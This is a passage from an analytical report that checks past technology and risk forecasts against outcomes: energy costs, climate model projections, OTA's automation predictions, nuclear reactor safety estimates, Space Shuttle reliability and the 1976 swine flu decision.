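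Wind power costs also fell far more between 2015 and 2020 than experts had predicted in a 2015 survey, according to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021). Experts surveyed in 2020 predicted costs for 2050 that were half those predicted in the 2015 survey.

Nuclear power is the best-known exception to the trend of falling technology costs. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts*, observe that it grew as fast in the 1970s as some renewable technologies have since, but without their steady fall in cost. A forecast that assumed its cost would fall 20% with each doubling of cumulative production would have been badly wrong. Specialists' forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were also too low, by a factor of about three for several decades, according to *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015).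 Forecasters made the opposite error with solar, overestimating its cost.

A trend can also hold for one part of a technology and fail for another. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that the cost of wind turbines has fallen by about 4% a year since 1980, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, haven't fallen. They expect the cost of wind power to level off at around $35 per megawatt-hour as a result. For solar, both kinds of cost have fallen by about 12% a year. If that trend continues, solar power would cost $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, while Wright's law with a plausible slowdown in building gives $12 to $15.

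It is hard to know in advance whether a new technology's costs will behave like those of solar panels or those of reactors. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a promising method. Sievert and colleagues asked experts how complex a technology's design is and how much builders must adapt it to each site. They then looked up how fast costs had fallen for technologies with similar ratings. For solar panels, onshore wind and solar thermal plants, the resulting ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of the actual costs. The test covered only three technologies, and the researchers already knew how their costs had turned out. But it makes sense to ask engineers about engineering instead of prices.

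### Climate projections since 1970

Climate scientists have a better way to deal with failed assumptions. A projection of global warming combines a physical model with an assumption about future emissions. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, tested the two separately. They compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with observed temperatures up to 2017, or up to the year the projection ended. They counted a projection as a match if the uncertainty in projected and observed warming could explain the difference between them.

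Ten of the 17 matched as published. Four of the others projected too much warming and three too little.

Hausfather and colleagues then allowed for the wrong guesses about emissions by comparing warming with radiative forcing, the change in the earth's energy balance due to greenhouse gases and other causes, measured in watts per square metre. For each projection and for the observations, they divided the warming by the increase in forcing and multiplied by 3.7, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Suppose a model projected 0.3°C of warming per decade with forcing rising by 0.6 units, and the world warmed by 0.2°C with forcing rising by 0.4. The projected warming was 50% too high, but both give 1.85°C per doubling, so the model had the right relationship between forcing and warming.

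On this test, 14 of the 17 projections matched observations. The most famous is the middle scenario that James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988, which featured in testimony to Congress. It overestimated warming by about 54%, but its forcing also rose 27% faster than actual forcing. Adjusting for that difference leaves an overestimate of roughly 21%, which is within the uncertainty.

Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, on which 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than assuming no change in temperature.

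| Projection | Skill as published | Skill after allowing for forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, middle scenario | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Average of all projections | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The rise from 10 matches to 14 is less impressive because the average didn't improve. Nobody knows the actual forcing exactly, so the second test has wider margins of error for many projections, which makes a match easier. The study's stronger result is that even the earliest models did far better than an assumption of no change, at a time when many scientists thought the world had been cooling.

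Mitchell's projection shows why it is worth scoring a forecast's parts separately even when the overall result is right. As published, it has one of the best scores, but only because the model was too sensitive to forcing and Mitchell assumed too little forcing, so the two errors cancelled out. Someone who checked only the temperature would have trusted the model for the wrong reason. The IPCC's 1990 report, which also did poorly in Mullins's count, by contrast had good physics but projected forcing that rose 55% too fast.

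### Scoring a conditional forecast

Gavin Schmidt, one of Hausfather's co-authors, gives the reason for separating the two in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019). He argues that future emissions depend on how societies behave, which climate models do not represent. If people burned less coal than a modeller assumed, that does not show whether the model handles clouds or oceans correctly.

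The same procedure would work for other conditional forecasts. The forecaster writes down the assumptions as numbers and keeps a working copy of the model. When the forecast date arrives, a checker scores the forecast as published, then reruns the model with the actual inputs and scores the result. The checker also scores the assumptions if the forecaster presented them as likely. The EIA could do this with oil prices and economic growth, which it feeds into its model from outside. In its reviews, it names these as two main sources of error but doesn't estimate how much of each error they caused.

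The published forecast still needs its own score, because people act on the whole forecast. A town that planned its sea defences in 1988 around Hansen's middle scenario would have prepared for too much warming, whether the error was in the model's physics or the assumed emissions. Separate scores for the two help those who must decide whether to fix the model or the assumptions.

The correction works badly when the assumed inputs are very different from the real ones. Hansen's lowest scenario, for example, assumed roughly constant forcing after 2000, and it failed the second test even though it came from the same model as the other two scenarios.

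A further problem with energy forecasts is that their inputs and outputs affect each other. Warming has had little effect on emissions so far, so someone checking a climate model can treat emissions as a separate input. But subsidies help make solar panels cheap, and cheap panels make governments more willing to set ambitious targets. If a checker puts the actual policies into an old energy model, some of those policies will be there only because costs fell faster than the model projected. The corrected score will then overstate the forecast's accuracy, because the new inputs partly reflect the fall in costs that the forecaster missed.

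## Forecasts of a technology's effects on society

Claims about a technology's effects on society were the main work of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) under its founding act, but researchers have checked these claims least. Nobody appears to have scored OTA's forecasts systematically, although its reports are public and the newest are 30 years old. Retrospectives on the agency deal mostly with how it served Congress. Hill (2002), in *The congressional office of technology assessment*, analysed what Congress contributed to the assessment process. OTA's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* presents the agency's legacy as the legislation that drew on its work.

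According to the Congressional Research Service, critics complained that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was inconsistent in identifying the social and ethical implications of technology. That may be fair, but testing it would require a list of the implications OTA foresaw and those it missed.

### Machines and their consequences

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions that Americans made in those 50 years with what happened. Predictions of technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of technical change. Overall, fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were in the process of coming true, a poor result given that even the most recent were about 35 years old.

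Wise found that forecasters' general technical knowledge was at best weakly related to their accuracy, and that their knowledge of the particular field was unrelated to it. More surprisingly, predictions of no change were no more accurate than predictions of change. This may be because people seldom publish a prediction of no change unless others already expect change.

The historian Jill Lepore concluded that most of the machines forecast in a 1968 book of essays about the world of 2018 now exist, but that most of the consequences were nothing like the forecasts. The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018), a blog post on Lepore's article, gives the example of J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs. Pierce correctly expected people to send pictures and text, and to operate distant computers, almost as widely as they used the telephone, but would not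 guess what this would do to the world. Lepore's conclusion agrees with Wise's, though it is one reader's judgement and not based on a count.

### The Atlantic cable and the telephone

Between 1971 and 1977, the US National Science Foundation funded 43 technology assessments and 23 related studies. It also supported retrospective assessments, in which researchers asked what people could have foreseen about an old technology at the time and compared that with what happened.

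*A Retrospective Technology Assessment* (Coates and Finn, 1979) examined the transatlantic telegraph cable of 1866. Before the cable, an American merchant waited at least four weeks for a reply from an agent in Europe. People could easily foresee faster replies, but not what merchants would do as a result.

Vary Coates, one of the editors, had developed a simple model of these effects with the futurist Joseph Coates. In this model, an organisation first uses a new technology to do its existing work more efficiently. It then reorganises itself to suit the technology, and later takes up activities that used to be impossible. Other organisations appear or change in response, and users' demands alter the technology itself. A forecaster who knows the existing work and the new technology can say something useful about the first stage, but the later stages depend on choices that nobody has made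 yet.

In a fuller study of forecasts, *Forecasting the Telephone*, the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool (1982) compared what people expected of the telephone with the effects it had. Pool was one of the 1968 essayists whom Lepore found more prescient. His team at MIT searched books, magazines and the writings of engineers and telephone executives for predictions made between 1876 and 1940, on subjects from business to crime and the shape of cities.

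Pool concluded that the best forecasters combined technical knowledge with an analysis of the market. In 1878 Alexander Graham Bell described to investors a network of wires that would connect homes, shops and factories through a central office. Bell knew that this was technically possible and had thought about who would pay for it. Many experts understood only the technology or only the market. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* quotes Elisha Gray, a rival inventor, who wrote in 1875 that the "talking telegraph" was scientifically interesting but had no commercial value. William Orton, president of Western Union, understood the market for telegrams and reportedly turned down an offer to buy Bell's patents for $100,000.

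Technical knowledge alone left forecasters with too many possibilities. For example, many people expected the telephone to be a broadcasting medium. According to American Heritage, Bell impressed the judges at an 1876 exhibition with a recitation of Hamlet's soliloquy by telephone, and a telephone newspaper founded in Hungary in 1893 gained more than 6,000 subscribers. The engineering was sound, but radio later did the same job better. To predict the telephone's main use, a forecaster had to compare it with other ways people could get news or talk to one another.

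Pool's conclusion is plausible, but it rests on a single technology that succeeded. Promoters of failed inventions often had engineering knowledge and business plans too, and a study of the telephone leaves them out. Bell and the telephone executives could also build what they predicted, so a government panel that copied their analysis would still lack their control over the outcome.

Pool found the telephone's effects hard to establish even with hindsight, remarking that "post-diction is almost as hard as prediction". The telephone helped companies put their offices in city skyscrapers, far from their factories, but it also helped people move to the suburbs. As a result, there is evidence for both forecasts of denser cities and forecasts of sprawl.

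### Two OTA reports on automation

Two reports by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) illustrate its claims about technology's effects. They were picked from the long list in the OTA Archive's *OTA Publications* and can't show how often such claims were right. *Automation of America's Offices, 1985-2000* (1985) covers a period that has ended, and official statistics exist for many of its subjects. It repeats a forecast from the other report, a 1984 study of factories. Vary Coates directed the office study and used the same model as in the work on the Atlantic cable.

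OTA predicted the spread of office computers well. It expected nearly every office to have a computer by the mid-1990s, with at least one terminal for every two or three workers. By 1993, nearly half of all employed Americans, including farm and factory workers, used a computer at work, up from a quarter in 1984.

OTA reasoned that office employment depends on how much information offices handle and how much labour each unit of information takes. Computers would increase the amount of information and reduce the labour per unit. Suppose the amount grows by 5% a year. If the labour per unit falls by 4% a year, office employment is 13% higher after 15 years. If it falls by 6% a year, employment is 18% lower. A forecaster therefore has to know both rates quite precisely just to say whether jobs will increase or decrease.

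OTA forecast that office jobs would most likely grow more slowly and eventually decline from a peak in the 1990s, though it described this as a judgement call. Its evidence for an early effect was thin. For example, it noted that new firms hired nearly 5% fewer people in 1984 than in 1983, but that drop could have had many causes.

Other forecasters disagreed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that clerical jobs would grow by 24% to 29% between 1982 and 1995. In *Clerical Employment and Technological Change* (1986), Hunt and Hunt reviewed 30 years of evidence and projected that new technology would not reduce demand for clerical workers. The GAO, Congress's auditor, had said in *Advances In Automation Prompt Concern Over Increased U.S. Unemployment* (1982) that the probability of a long-run rise in unemployment was unknown.

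The government's household survey, which asks people about their work, gives these approximate figures.

| Occupation | Employed in 1983 | Employed in 2000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All occupations | 100.8 million | 135.2 million | +34% |
| Managers and professionals | 23.6 million | 40.9 million | +73% |
| Clerical and administrative support | 16.4 million | 18.7 million | +14% |
| Secretaries | 3.9 million | 2.6 million | −33% |
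| Data-entry keyers | 0.3 million | 0.7 million | More than doubled |

OTA was right that clerical employment would grow slowly, but almost certainly wrong about office jobs as a whole. The count of managers and professionals includes non-office workers such as teachers and nurses, but it grew so much that total office employment is very unlikely to have fallen. Clerical employment did eventually decline. In the employers' survey, which counts jobs differently, office and administrative support jobs fell from about 23 million in 2000 to fewer than 20 million in the early 2020s. OTA foresaw the decline in clerical work but expected it several years too early. Hunt and Hunt's projection held until about 2000.

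The Bureau did worse. It expected 4.5 to 5.5 million more clerical jobs by 1995, but the household survey shows a gain of only 2.3 million in the 17 years to 2000. It also projected that the number of secretaries would increase by at least 24%, but it fell by a third. Employers changing job titles may explain some of the fall, but hardly all of it.

OTA had identified the problem in advance. The Bureau's model forecast each industry's growth and then projected roughly proportional growth in its occupations, with some adjustment for new technology. Its equations allowed only one way of producing each good, so they could not represent a company that replaced typists with computers. The model also couldn't distinguish the effects of technology from those of a recession. If an occupation had shrunk between 1979 and 1982, the Bureau's analysts generally blamed the recession and expected the jobs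 to come back.

OTA was less successful on data entry, the typing of information into computers. It expected scanners, direct links between computers, and customer-operated machines to remove much of this work. It was right about the technology, and it qualified the forecast by saying that jobs would fall "for a given volume of data". But the volume grew so much that by 2000 there were more data-entry keyers than before. The Bureau had also expected a decline, of about 10%.

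OTA also worried that having fewer office jobs would leave people permanently out of work. Unemployment instead fell from 7.2% in 1985 to 4.0% in 2000. This doesn't show that computers created jobs overall, because the economy was also booming for other reasons.

### Skills, monitoring and place of work

OTA's claims about working conditions are harder to score. OTA wrote that managers could use office automation to make jobs more interesting or to de-skill them, which means standardising tasks until the computer directs and paces the worker. It added that the result would depend largely on the managers. This forecast allows both outcomes, so it can't be proved wrong, and Mullins's rules would exclude it. Still, later research supports OTA's reasoning. The economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane studied a large bank that began processing images of cheques instead of the paper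 originals. In one department computers took over part of the clerks' work, while in another managers used the same system to combine narrow jobs into broader ones.

OTA warned that using computers to monitor and pace work would add to stress, and that stress-related illness might become the greatest public health problem among office workers. Monitoring did spread, and by 2001 more than three-quarters of the large companies that answered an American Management Association survey recorded or reviewed their employees' communications and activities. But much of this monitoring was of email and web use, whereas OTA was more worried about computers that controlled the pace of clerical work. The spread of monitoring also does not show that it made people ill.

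OTA made a much clearer claim about health. Some office workers feared that computer screens caused miscarriages, and OTA concluded that there was no good basis for the fear. In 1991 government researchers reported that telephone operators who used screens had no more miscarriages than operators who did not. Unlike most claims about a technology's effects, this one involved a single physical cause and a medical outcome, and researchers could find similar workers who were not exposed.

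OTA expected that home-based clerical work "could increase significantly in the next few years". In the census, 3.0% of all American workers worked at home in 1990 and 3.3% in 2000. The share reached about 18% in 2021 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The technology had made home working possible, as OTA expected, but most employers did not adopt it until they had to. OTA also forecast that data entry in low-wage countries would probably stop expanding if machines reduced the need for typing, but could grow considerably if communications improved. These conditional forecasts are reasonable, though together they cover most of what could have happened.

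The 1984 factory report forecast that white-collar workers would make up a larger share of manufacturing employment. Payroll statistics do not measure this exactly, but they count production workers separately, and all other workers made up about three in ten manufacturing employees in both 1984 and 2000. By this measure, the forecast seems to have failed. However, manufacturers also hired outside firms to do some of their office work, and statisticians count those firms' employees in other industries, so the white-collar share of the work may have grown without appearing in manufacturing payrolls.

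### Medical forecasts checked after a few years

The results were more encouraging for a set of medical forecasts that covered a much shorter period. ECRI Institute, a non-profit that advises hospitals on technology, checked its early predictions about four technologies: single-room proton beam therapy for cancer, three-dimensional breast X-rays, heart valves that doctors insert through a blood vessel, and robot-assisted surgery. It compared forecasts published between 2007 and 2010 with updates from late 2013 and 2014. According to 24x7, a trade magazine about hospital equipment, 15 of the 20 predictions (75%) were still sound when the technologies reached routine care.

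ECRI produced this figure by grading its own work, comparing its early forecasts with its later ones instead of with a final outcome. The study included only technologies that had reached routine use, so it left out forecasts about medical inventions that failed. The sample of twenty predictions is also small, and effectively smaller still because all five errors concerned two of the technologies.

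ECRI's researchers concluded that revising forecasts frequently could make them more accurate, especially for complex technologies that change how doctors treat a disease. This is almost certainly true, since a later forecast can use more evidence and covers a shorter period. Revision helps a hospital that can delay its decision or an insurer that can change its coverage each year, but it does little for a hospital that has already spent tens of millions of dollars on a proton beam machine. ECRI's president, Jeffrey Lerner, said the researchers were surprised that so few forecasters examined their own work.

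### Why effects are hard to forecast

People adapt to a technology in ways that can reverse its most obvious effect. OTA gave cash machines as an example of how customers could take over clerks' work. American banks had about 400,000 cash machines by 2010, yet they employed slightly more tellers than in 1980. According to the economist James Bessen, cash machines allowed a branch to operate with fewer tellers, so branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. Teller jobs have since declined, partly because of online banking, but a forecaster who predicted in 1985 that cash machines would reduce the number of tellers would have been wrong for at least 25 years.

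Governments also respond, sometimes to the forecast itself. By 1985, West Germany and France already required eye examinations for people who worked at screens, and Sweden had standards for regular breaks. These rules may have prevented some of the predicted eyestrain.

Majone (1977), in *Technology Assessment in a Dialectic Key*, argued that technology and institutions shape each other, because institutions influence which alternatives inventors consider. It is therefore misleading to treat a technology as an outside force with measurable effects on society. For example, office computers became easier to use partly because small firms and non-specialists were buying them, and these buyers bought more because the computers were easy to use.

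The checker then has to separate the technology's effect from other causes. The number of secretaries fell while computers spread, but managers also cut costs, job titles changed and women gained access to better-paid work. Researchers can sometimes compare similar firms or groups, as they did with the telephone operators. But by 2000 every comparable country had office computers, so none could serve as a comparison.

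### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British technology policy scholar David Collingridge argued that early in a technology's life, a government can change its course fairly easily but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, companies have built factories and people have organised their lives around the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive.

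The telephone only partly fits this description. Some people foresaw its main use within two years of its invention, but a government in 1878 would have heard from Bell, Gray and broadcasting enthusiasts, and would have had no reliable way to tell who was right.

Office computers don't fit very well the idea that a technology is easy to steer early and hard to change later. Thousands of organisations bought them a few at a time, so Congress could not easily have steered the technology even at the start. Some of the harms were easy to reduce later. Employers replace screens and chairs every few years anyway, and in 1990, long after computers had become common, the European Community adopted minimum requirements for screen work, including breaks and eye tests. Reversing the loss of secretarial jobs would have been far harder, because companies had reorganised their work around managers who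 typed their own letters.

Collingridge's answer to the dilemma was to rely less on prediction and favour technologies and policies that are easy to correct when they turn out badly. The office cases support this advice where the harm comes from equipment that wears out. They also suggest that he was too optimistic about how much people learn by waiting, because economists still disagree, four decades after OTA's report, about how much office computers affected employment and wages.

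## Estimated probabilities of rare disasters

Collingridge's advice to correct a technology once its harms appear is of little use when the first harm could be a catastrophe. A regulator licensing a reactor needs to estimate the probability of a disaster beforehand, usually one that has never happened. In three American cases from the 1970s and 1980s, experts had such estimates, written or unwritten, but decision-makers were often told something different.

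### The Reactor Safety Study

In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and its officials wanted to convince the public that serious accidents were very unlikely. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation in 1975, and its historian describes the officials' effort in an article, NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor, and Saul Levine, of the AEC staff, led a three-year project to calculate the risk. They published the result as NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400 after its report number.

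The team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a broken pipe, and traces what might happen next. A fault tree starts with a failure, such as emergency cooling that doesn't work, and traces its possible causes. It joins causes with "and" if all of them must occur and with "or" if one is enough.

In an invented example, a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation. The core then melts if the emergency cooling fails, which happens if both of its pumps fail or if its power supply fails. Each pump fails once in 100 attempts and the power supply once in 10,000. If the pumps fail independently, both fail once in 100 × 100 = 10,000 attempts. Adding the power failures gives 2 in 10,000, or one in 5,000. Multiplying by the chance of a broken pipe gives one melted core in 5 million years of operation. Analysts do the same for every other chain of failures they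 can think of and add up the results.

Rasmussen's team estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one in 200 per year for the 100 reactors the United States expected to have by 1980. It expected most melts to kill nobody. It put the chance of an accident at any of the 100 reactors causing 1,000 or more early deaths at one in a million per year, about the same as the chance of a meteor hitting a populated area. The team said its accident probabilities could be off by a factor of five either way, which for core melts means between one in 100,000 and one in 4,000 per reactor per year.

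### The Lewis review

Critics attacked the calculations so strongly that in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, that included both critics and defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues approved of the method but not of how the team had applied it. They could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were certain that the error bounds were, in general, "greatly understated".

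Some of the team's choices probably made the estimate too high. The team did not account for operators' ability to improvise during an accident, and it used many cautious assumptions taken from regulators. Other problems probably made the estimate too low. Nobody can list every chain of failures, and the team dealt poorly with common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safety devices at once.

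Common causes can make a disaster much more likely. Suppose that in the invented example one pump failure in ten comes from something that stops both pumps, such as a flood. Both pumps then fail together about once in 1,000 attempts instead of once in 10,000, and the core melts about six times as often. An analyst who measured each pump's failure rate perfectly would still miss this.

Lewis and colleagues also doubted the study's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the risk. They criticised the executive summary, the part that the public and policy makers read most, for not making the uncertainties clear enough. The NRC disavowed the summary. Two months later, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a small loss of coolant and mistakes by its operators. Rasmussen's team had named both as important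 sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was neglecting them. The study was thus a good guide to which dangers deserved attention, whether or not its overall figure was right.

The study's defenders disputed much of this, but not the central point. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the estimated risk was most likely 12 times too high and that the error bars were 13 times too small.

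### The estimate against the record

Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, counted four core-melt accidents in power reactors over 14,766 reactor-years to the end of 2011: one in Scotland in 1967, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is a rate of one per 3,700 reactor-years, with a 95% confidence interval from one in 1,442 to one in 13,548.

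If the 1975 figure had been right for all these reactors, the expected number of accidents would have been 14,766/20,000, or 0.74. For rare, independent events, the Poisson formula gives the probability of exactly x events when λ are expected:

P(x) = e^(−λ) × λ^x / x!

With λ = 0.74, the probabilities of zero, one, two and three accidents are 47.8%, 35.3%, 13.0% and 3.2%, leaving about 0.7% for four or more. The 1975 figure therefore looks too low, although the top of the study's range, one in 4,000, fits the record well.

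One objection is that the study covered American water-cooled reactors, while most of these accidents happened in other countries, some in quite different reactors. The Chernobyl reactor was a Soviet design that used graphite, and the Scottish one was cooled by gas. Excluding accidents for these reasons changes the result a lot.

| Record | Accidents | Reactor-years | Expected at 1 in 20,000 | Chance of at least this many |
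|---|---|---|---|---|
| All power reactors | 4 | 14,766 | 0.74 | 0.7% |
| Water-cooled designs like those in the study | 2 | Fewer than 14,766 | Less than 0.74 | Less than 17% |
| United States only | 1 | 3,731 | 0.19 | 17% |

The objection is fair for Chernobyl and the Scottish reactor. It is weaker for Fukushima, whose reactors were an American boiling-water type. That accident also began with an earthquake and a tsunami, and Rasmussen's team had counted earthquakes among the negligible causes. But the record for the relevant designs is too short to refute the 1975 figure. The American record alone is compatible with anything from about one melt in 700 reactor-years to one in 150,000.

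The estimated rate also depends on how accidents are counted. Rose and Sweeting treated Fukushima as one accident because a single tsunami caused it. Counting each of the three cores that melted there gives one melt in about 2,500 reactor-years. IMechE, the British mechanical engineers' institution, calculated a rate of one in 4,600 before Fukushima, using a list that included the 1957 fire at Windscale. Rose and Sweeting left Windscale out because that reactor made material for weapons. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* gives a later total of more than 18,500 reactor-years. With no further melts, that total lowers Rose and Sweeting's rate to about one in 4,600 as well.

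### What a quiet record can show

When Rasmussen's team published, American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown. Such a record can establish only an upper bound on the chance of disaster. If each of n independent trials has a chance p of disaster, the chance of no disasters is (1 − p)^n, which for small p is close to e^(−pn). The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a record with no disasters would be only 5% likely. Setting e^(−pn) = 0.05 gives pn ≈ 3.0, so the bound is about 3/n.

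For 200 reactor-years without a core melt, the upper bound is 3/200, or one melt in 67 reactor-years. That is 300 times the rate the team calculated. To establish a rate below one in 20,000 from experience alone, the United States would have needed 60,000 reactor-years without a melt, or 600 years of running 100 reactors. The team's evidence that the rate was 300 times lower than the bound came entirely from its event and fault trees. The physicist Frank von Hippel, a member of the Lewis group, doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to be highly confident that the true rate was far below the limit set by experience.

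The rule assumes that the trials are alike, so years of safe operation are weaker evidence of safety for a reactor whose parts are wearing out or whose operators have grown careless. The rule also gives only an upper limit on the probability of failure, so a very safe system and a less safe one that has been lucky can have the same record. For a disaster that could happen only once, such as human extinction caused by AI, the record cannot include a past case.

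Near misses provide more information. On the Lewis group's recommendation, the NRC began to estimate how close each reported incident had come to damaging a core. Among 64,446 reports from 1969 to 2010, its analysts found 34 incidents with at least a one-in-1,000 chance of core damage, including three with at least a one-in-ten chance. Assigning each incident the lowest probability in its category gives a total of about 0.4 expected core melts in some 3,700 American reactor-years, or roughly one per 9,000 reactor-years. This calculation is crude, and its probabilities come from the same kind of model that the 1975 study used. But it is based on real incidents, and it suggests a rate at least twice what Rasmussen's team estimated.

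### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss when Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly one in 100 per flight, while managers put it at one in 100,000. He pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

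The 24 successful flights could not show whose estimate was right. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of one in eight on the failure rate, and even at the engineers' figure the shuttle had a 79% chance of flying 24 times without a loss. Other evidence favoured the engineers. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about one in 25. Feynman thought that one in 50 was reasonable for a mature rocket, and that special care might bring the rate below one in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people. They said that because the shuttle did, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0", which assumes that a crewed spacecraft is as safe as it needs to be.

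The shuttle programme ended in 2011 after 135 flights and two losses, the second being Columbia in 2003. The loss rate was about one in 68, with a 95% interval from about one in 19 to one in 560. The chance of two or more losses was 39% if the engineers' estimate was right, and less than one in a million if the managers' estimate was right.

Feynman interviewed the engineers after the Challenger accident, which may have made them more pessimistic. But one of the 110 flights after Challenger also ended in a loss, which would have had a probability of about one in 900 if the managers' figure were right. Those flights should have been safer than the earlier ones, because NASA had redesigned the boosters.

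Estimates for the main engines alone differed just as widely. Managers again said one failure in 100,000 flights, the manufacturer's engineers said one in 10,000, NASA's own engineers said one in 300, and an independent consultant said one or two in 100. In tests, the engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with 13 of those failures in the first half. From this record, Feynman roughly estimated that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more unexpected failure. Since a mission takes about 500 seconds, that is one failure per 500 engine flights, excluding problems NASA already knew about.

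No engine failure destroyed a shuttle in 135 flights, but that gives an upper bound of only one in 45 on the probability per flight. The bound doesn't exclude any of these estimates, even though the highest is 2,000 times the lowest. The managers' figure for the whole vehicle was discredited within thirty years of flying only because two accidents killed their crews.

NASA had paid too little attention to its near misses. On earlier flights hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the boosters, in one case a third of the way through a seal's radius. A test had shown that a seal failed only when cut through a full radius, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the seals to erode. He said any erosion was evidence that NASA didn't understand how the seals behaved, and that the next flight could erode them three times as deeply.

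### Why model error dominates small probabilities

A calculated probability holds only if the calculation is sound. Let p be the stated probability of a disaster, w the chance that the analysis is seriously wrong, and q the probability of the disaster if it is. The overall probability is then

P = (1 − w) × p + w × q

When p is large, the second term hardly matters. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, and there is a 1% chance of a serious mistake, in which case the true figure is 60%. The overall probability is 30.3%.

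When the estimated probability of a disaster is very small, the chance that the analysis is wrong can add more to the overall risk than the estimate itself. WISE International's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, an article from an anti-nuclear group, cites an estimate by the manufacturer Areva that its EPR reactor would suffer core damage once in 1.6 million years. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the analysts missed something important and the reactor is only as safe as past reactors, with one core melt in 3,700 years. The overall probability is then about one in 300,000 per year, more than five times Areva's figure, and four-fifths of it comes from the chance of a mistake. If Areva changed the design to make its estimated risk ten times lower, the overall probability would fall only to about one in 360,000 per year.

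The values of w and q are guesses, and a new reactor with a flaw in its safety analysis may still be safer than an old one. If q is one in 37,000, the overall probability is about one in 1.1 million, much closer to Areva's figure. But anyone who states a probability of one in 1.6 million is also making a claim about w. If a reactor with a flawed analysis is no safer than past reactors, the stated figure is roughly right only if far fewer than one in 400 such analyses contain a serious mistake. The 1975 study was the most thorough of its time, and it contained several serious mistakes.

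A safety body can reduce this problem by having outsiders look for causes missing from the estimate, which helps more than measuring the known causes more precisely. Lewis and colleagues also recommended that when data are lacking, analysts should state the limits of their knowledge and perhaps give an upper or lower bound, and should not be pressured to produce a single number.

### The swine flu programme of 1976

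Rasmussen's team and NASA's managers gave probabilities that were too precise or too small. In the swine flu case, the experts had reasonable estimates but did not share them. Joseph Califano, the new health secretary, later commissioned *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg 1978), a study of the episode by two Harvard professors.

In January 1976 a type of influenza normally found in pigs broke out among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. *The Swine Flu Affair* records one death, 13 illnesses and up to 500 infections. Investigators found no spread anywhere else. But scientists believed a related virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans, and almost nobody under 50 had any immunity.

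On 10 March a committee of vaccine experts met at the Center for Disease Control (CDC). According to *Sencer Decides*, the book's chapter on the meeting, most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic at 2% to 20%, though one prominent virologist thought it very likely. None argued for a number at the meeting, because they regarded these figures as personal judgement, not science. David Sencer, the CDC's director, then wrote a memorandum that described "a strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and recommended vaccinating the whole country.

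The next chapter, *Cooper Endorses*, describes how the claim reached senior officials. On 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, asked what the probability was, and an official answered "Unknown". Mathews took this to mean that it was at least greater than zero, and thought no government could explain to voters why it had ignored such a risk. The same day he wrote to the president's budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". He stated this as a certainty, although private estimates five days earlier had put the probability of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%.

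Mathews had also combined two questions, whether the virus would spread and whether it would be as deadly as in 1918. Few of the experts expected it to be that severe. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that some may have applied their private estimate to each question separately. If so, their estimates implied a chance of another 1918 between one in 25 (20% of 20%) and one in 2,500 (2% of 2%).

That difference matters to the decision. Suppose another 1918 would have killed a million Americans and vaccination would have saved half of them. At a probability of one in 25, the programme would save 20,000 lives on average, and at one in 2,500, only 200. Sencer had estimated the cost at $134 million. Even the lower figure might have justified making the vaccine as insurance, but it would be a much weaker reason to inject 200 million people before a second outbreak, since any new vaccine may have side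 effects. Mathews could not tell from the words "strong possibility" and "unknown" which of these situations he faced.

More than 40 million people received the vaccine, and swine flu never reappeared. The government suspended vaccination in December, after doctors linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, which Califano, in his introduction to Neustadt and Fineberg, describes as often paralysing and sometimes fatal.

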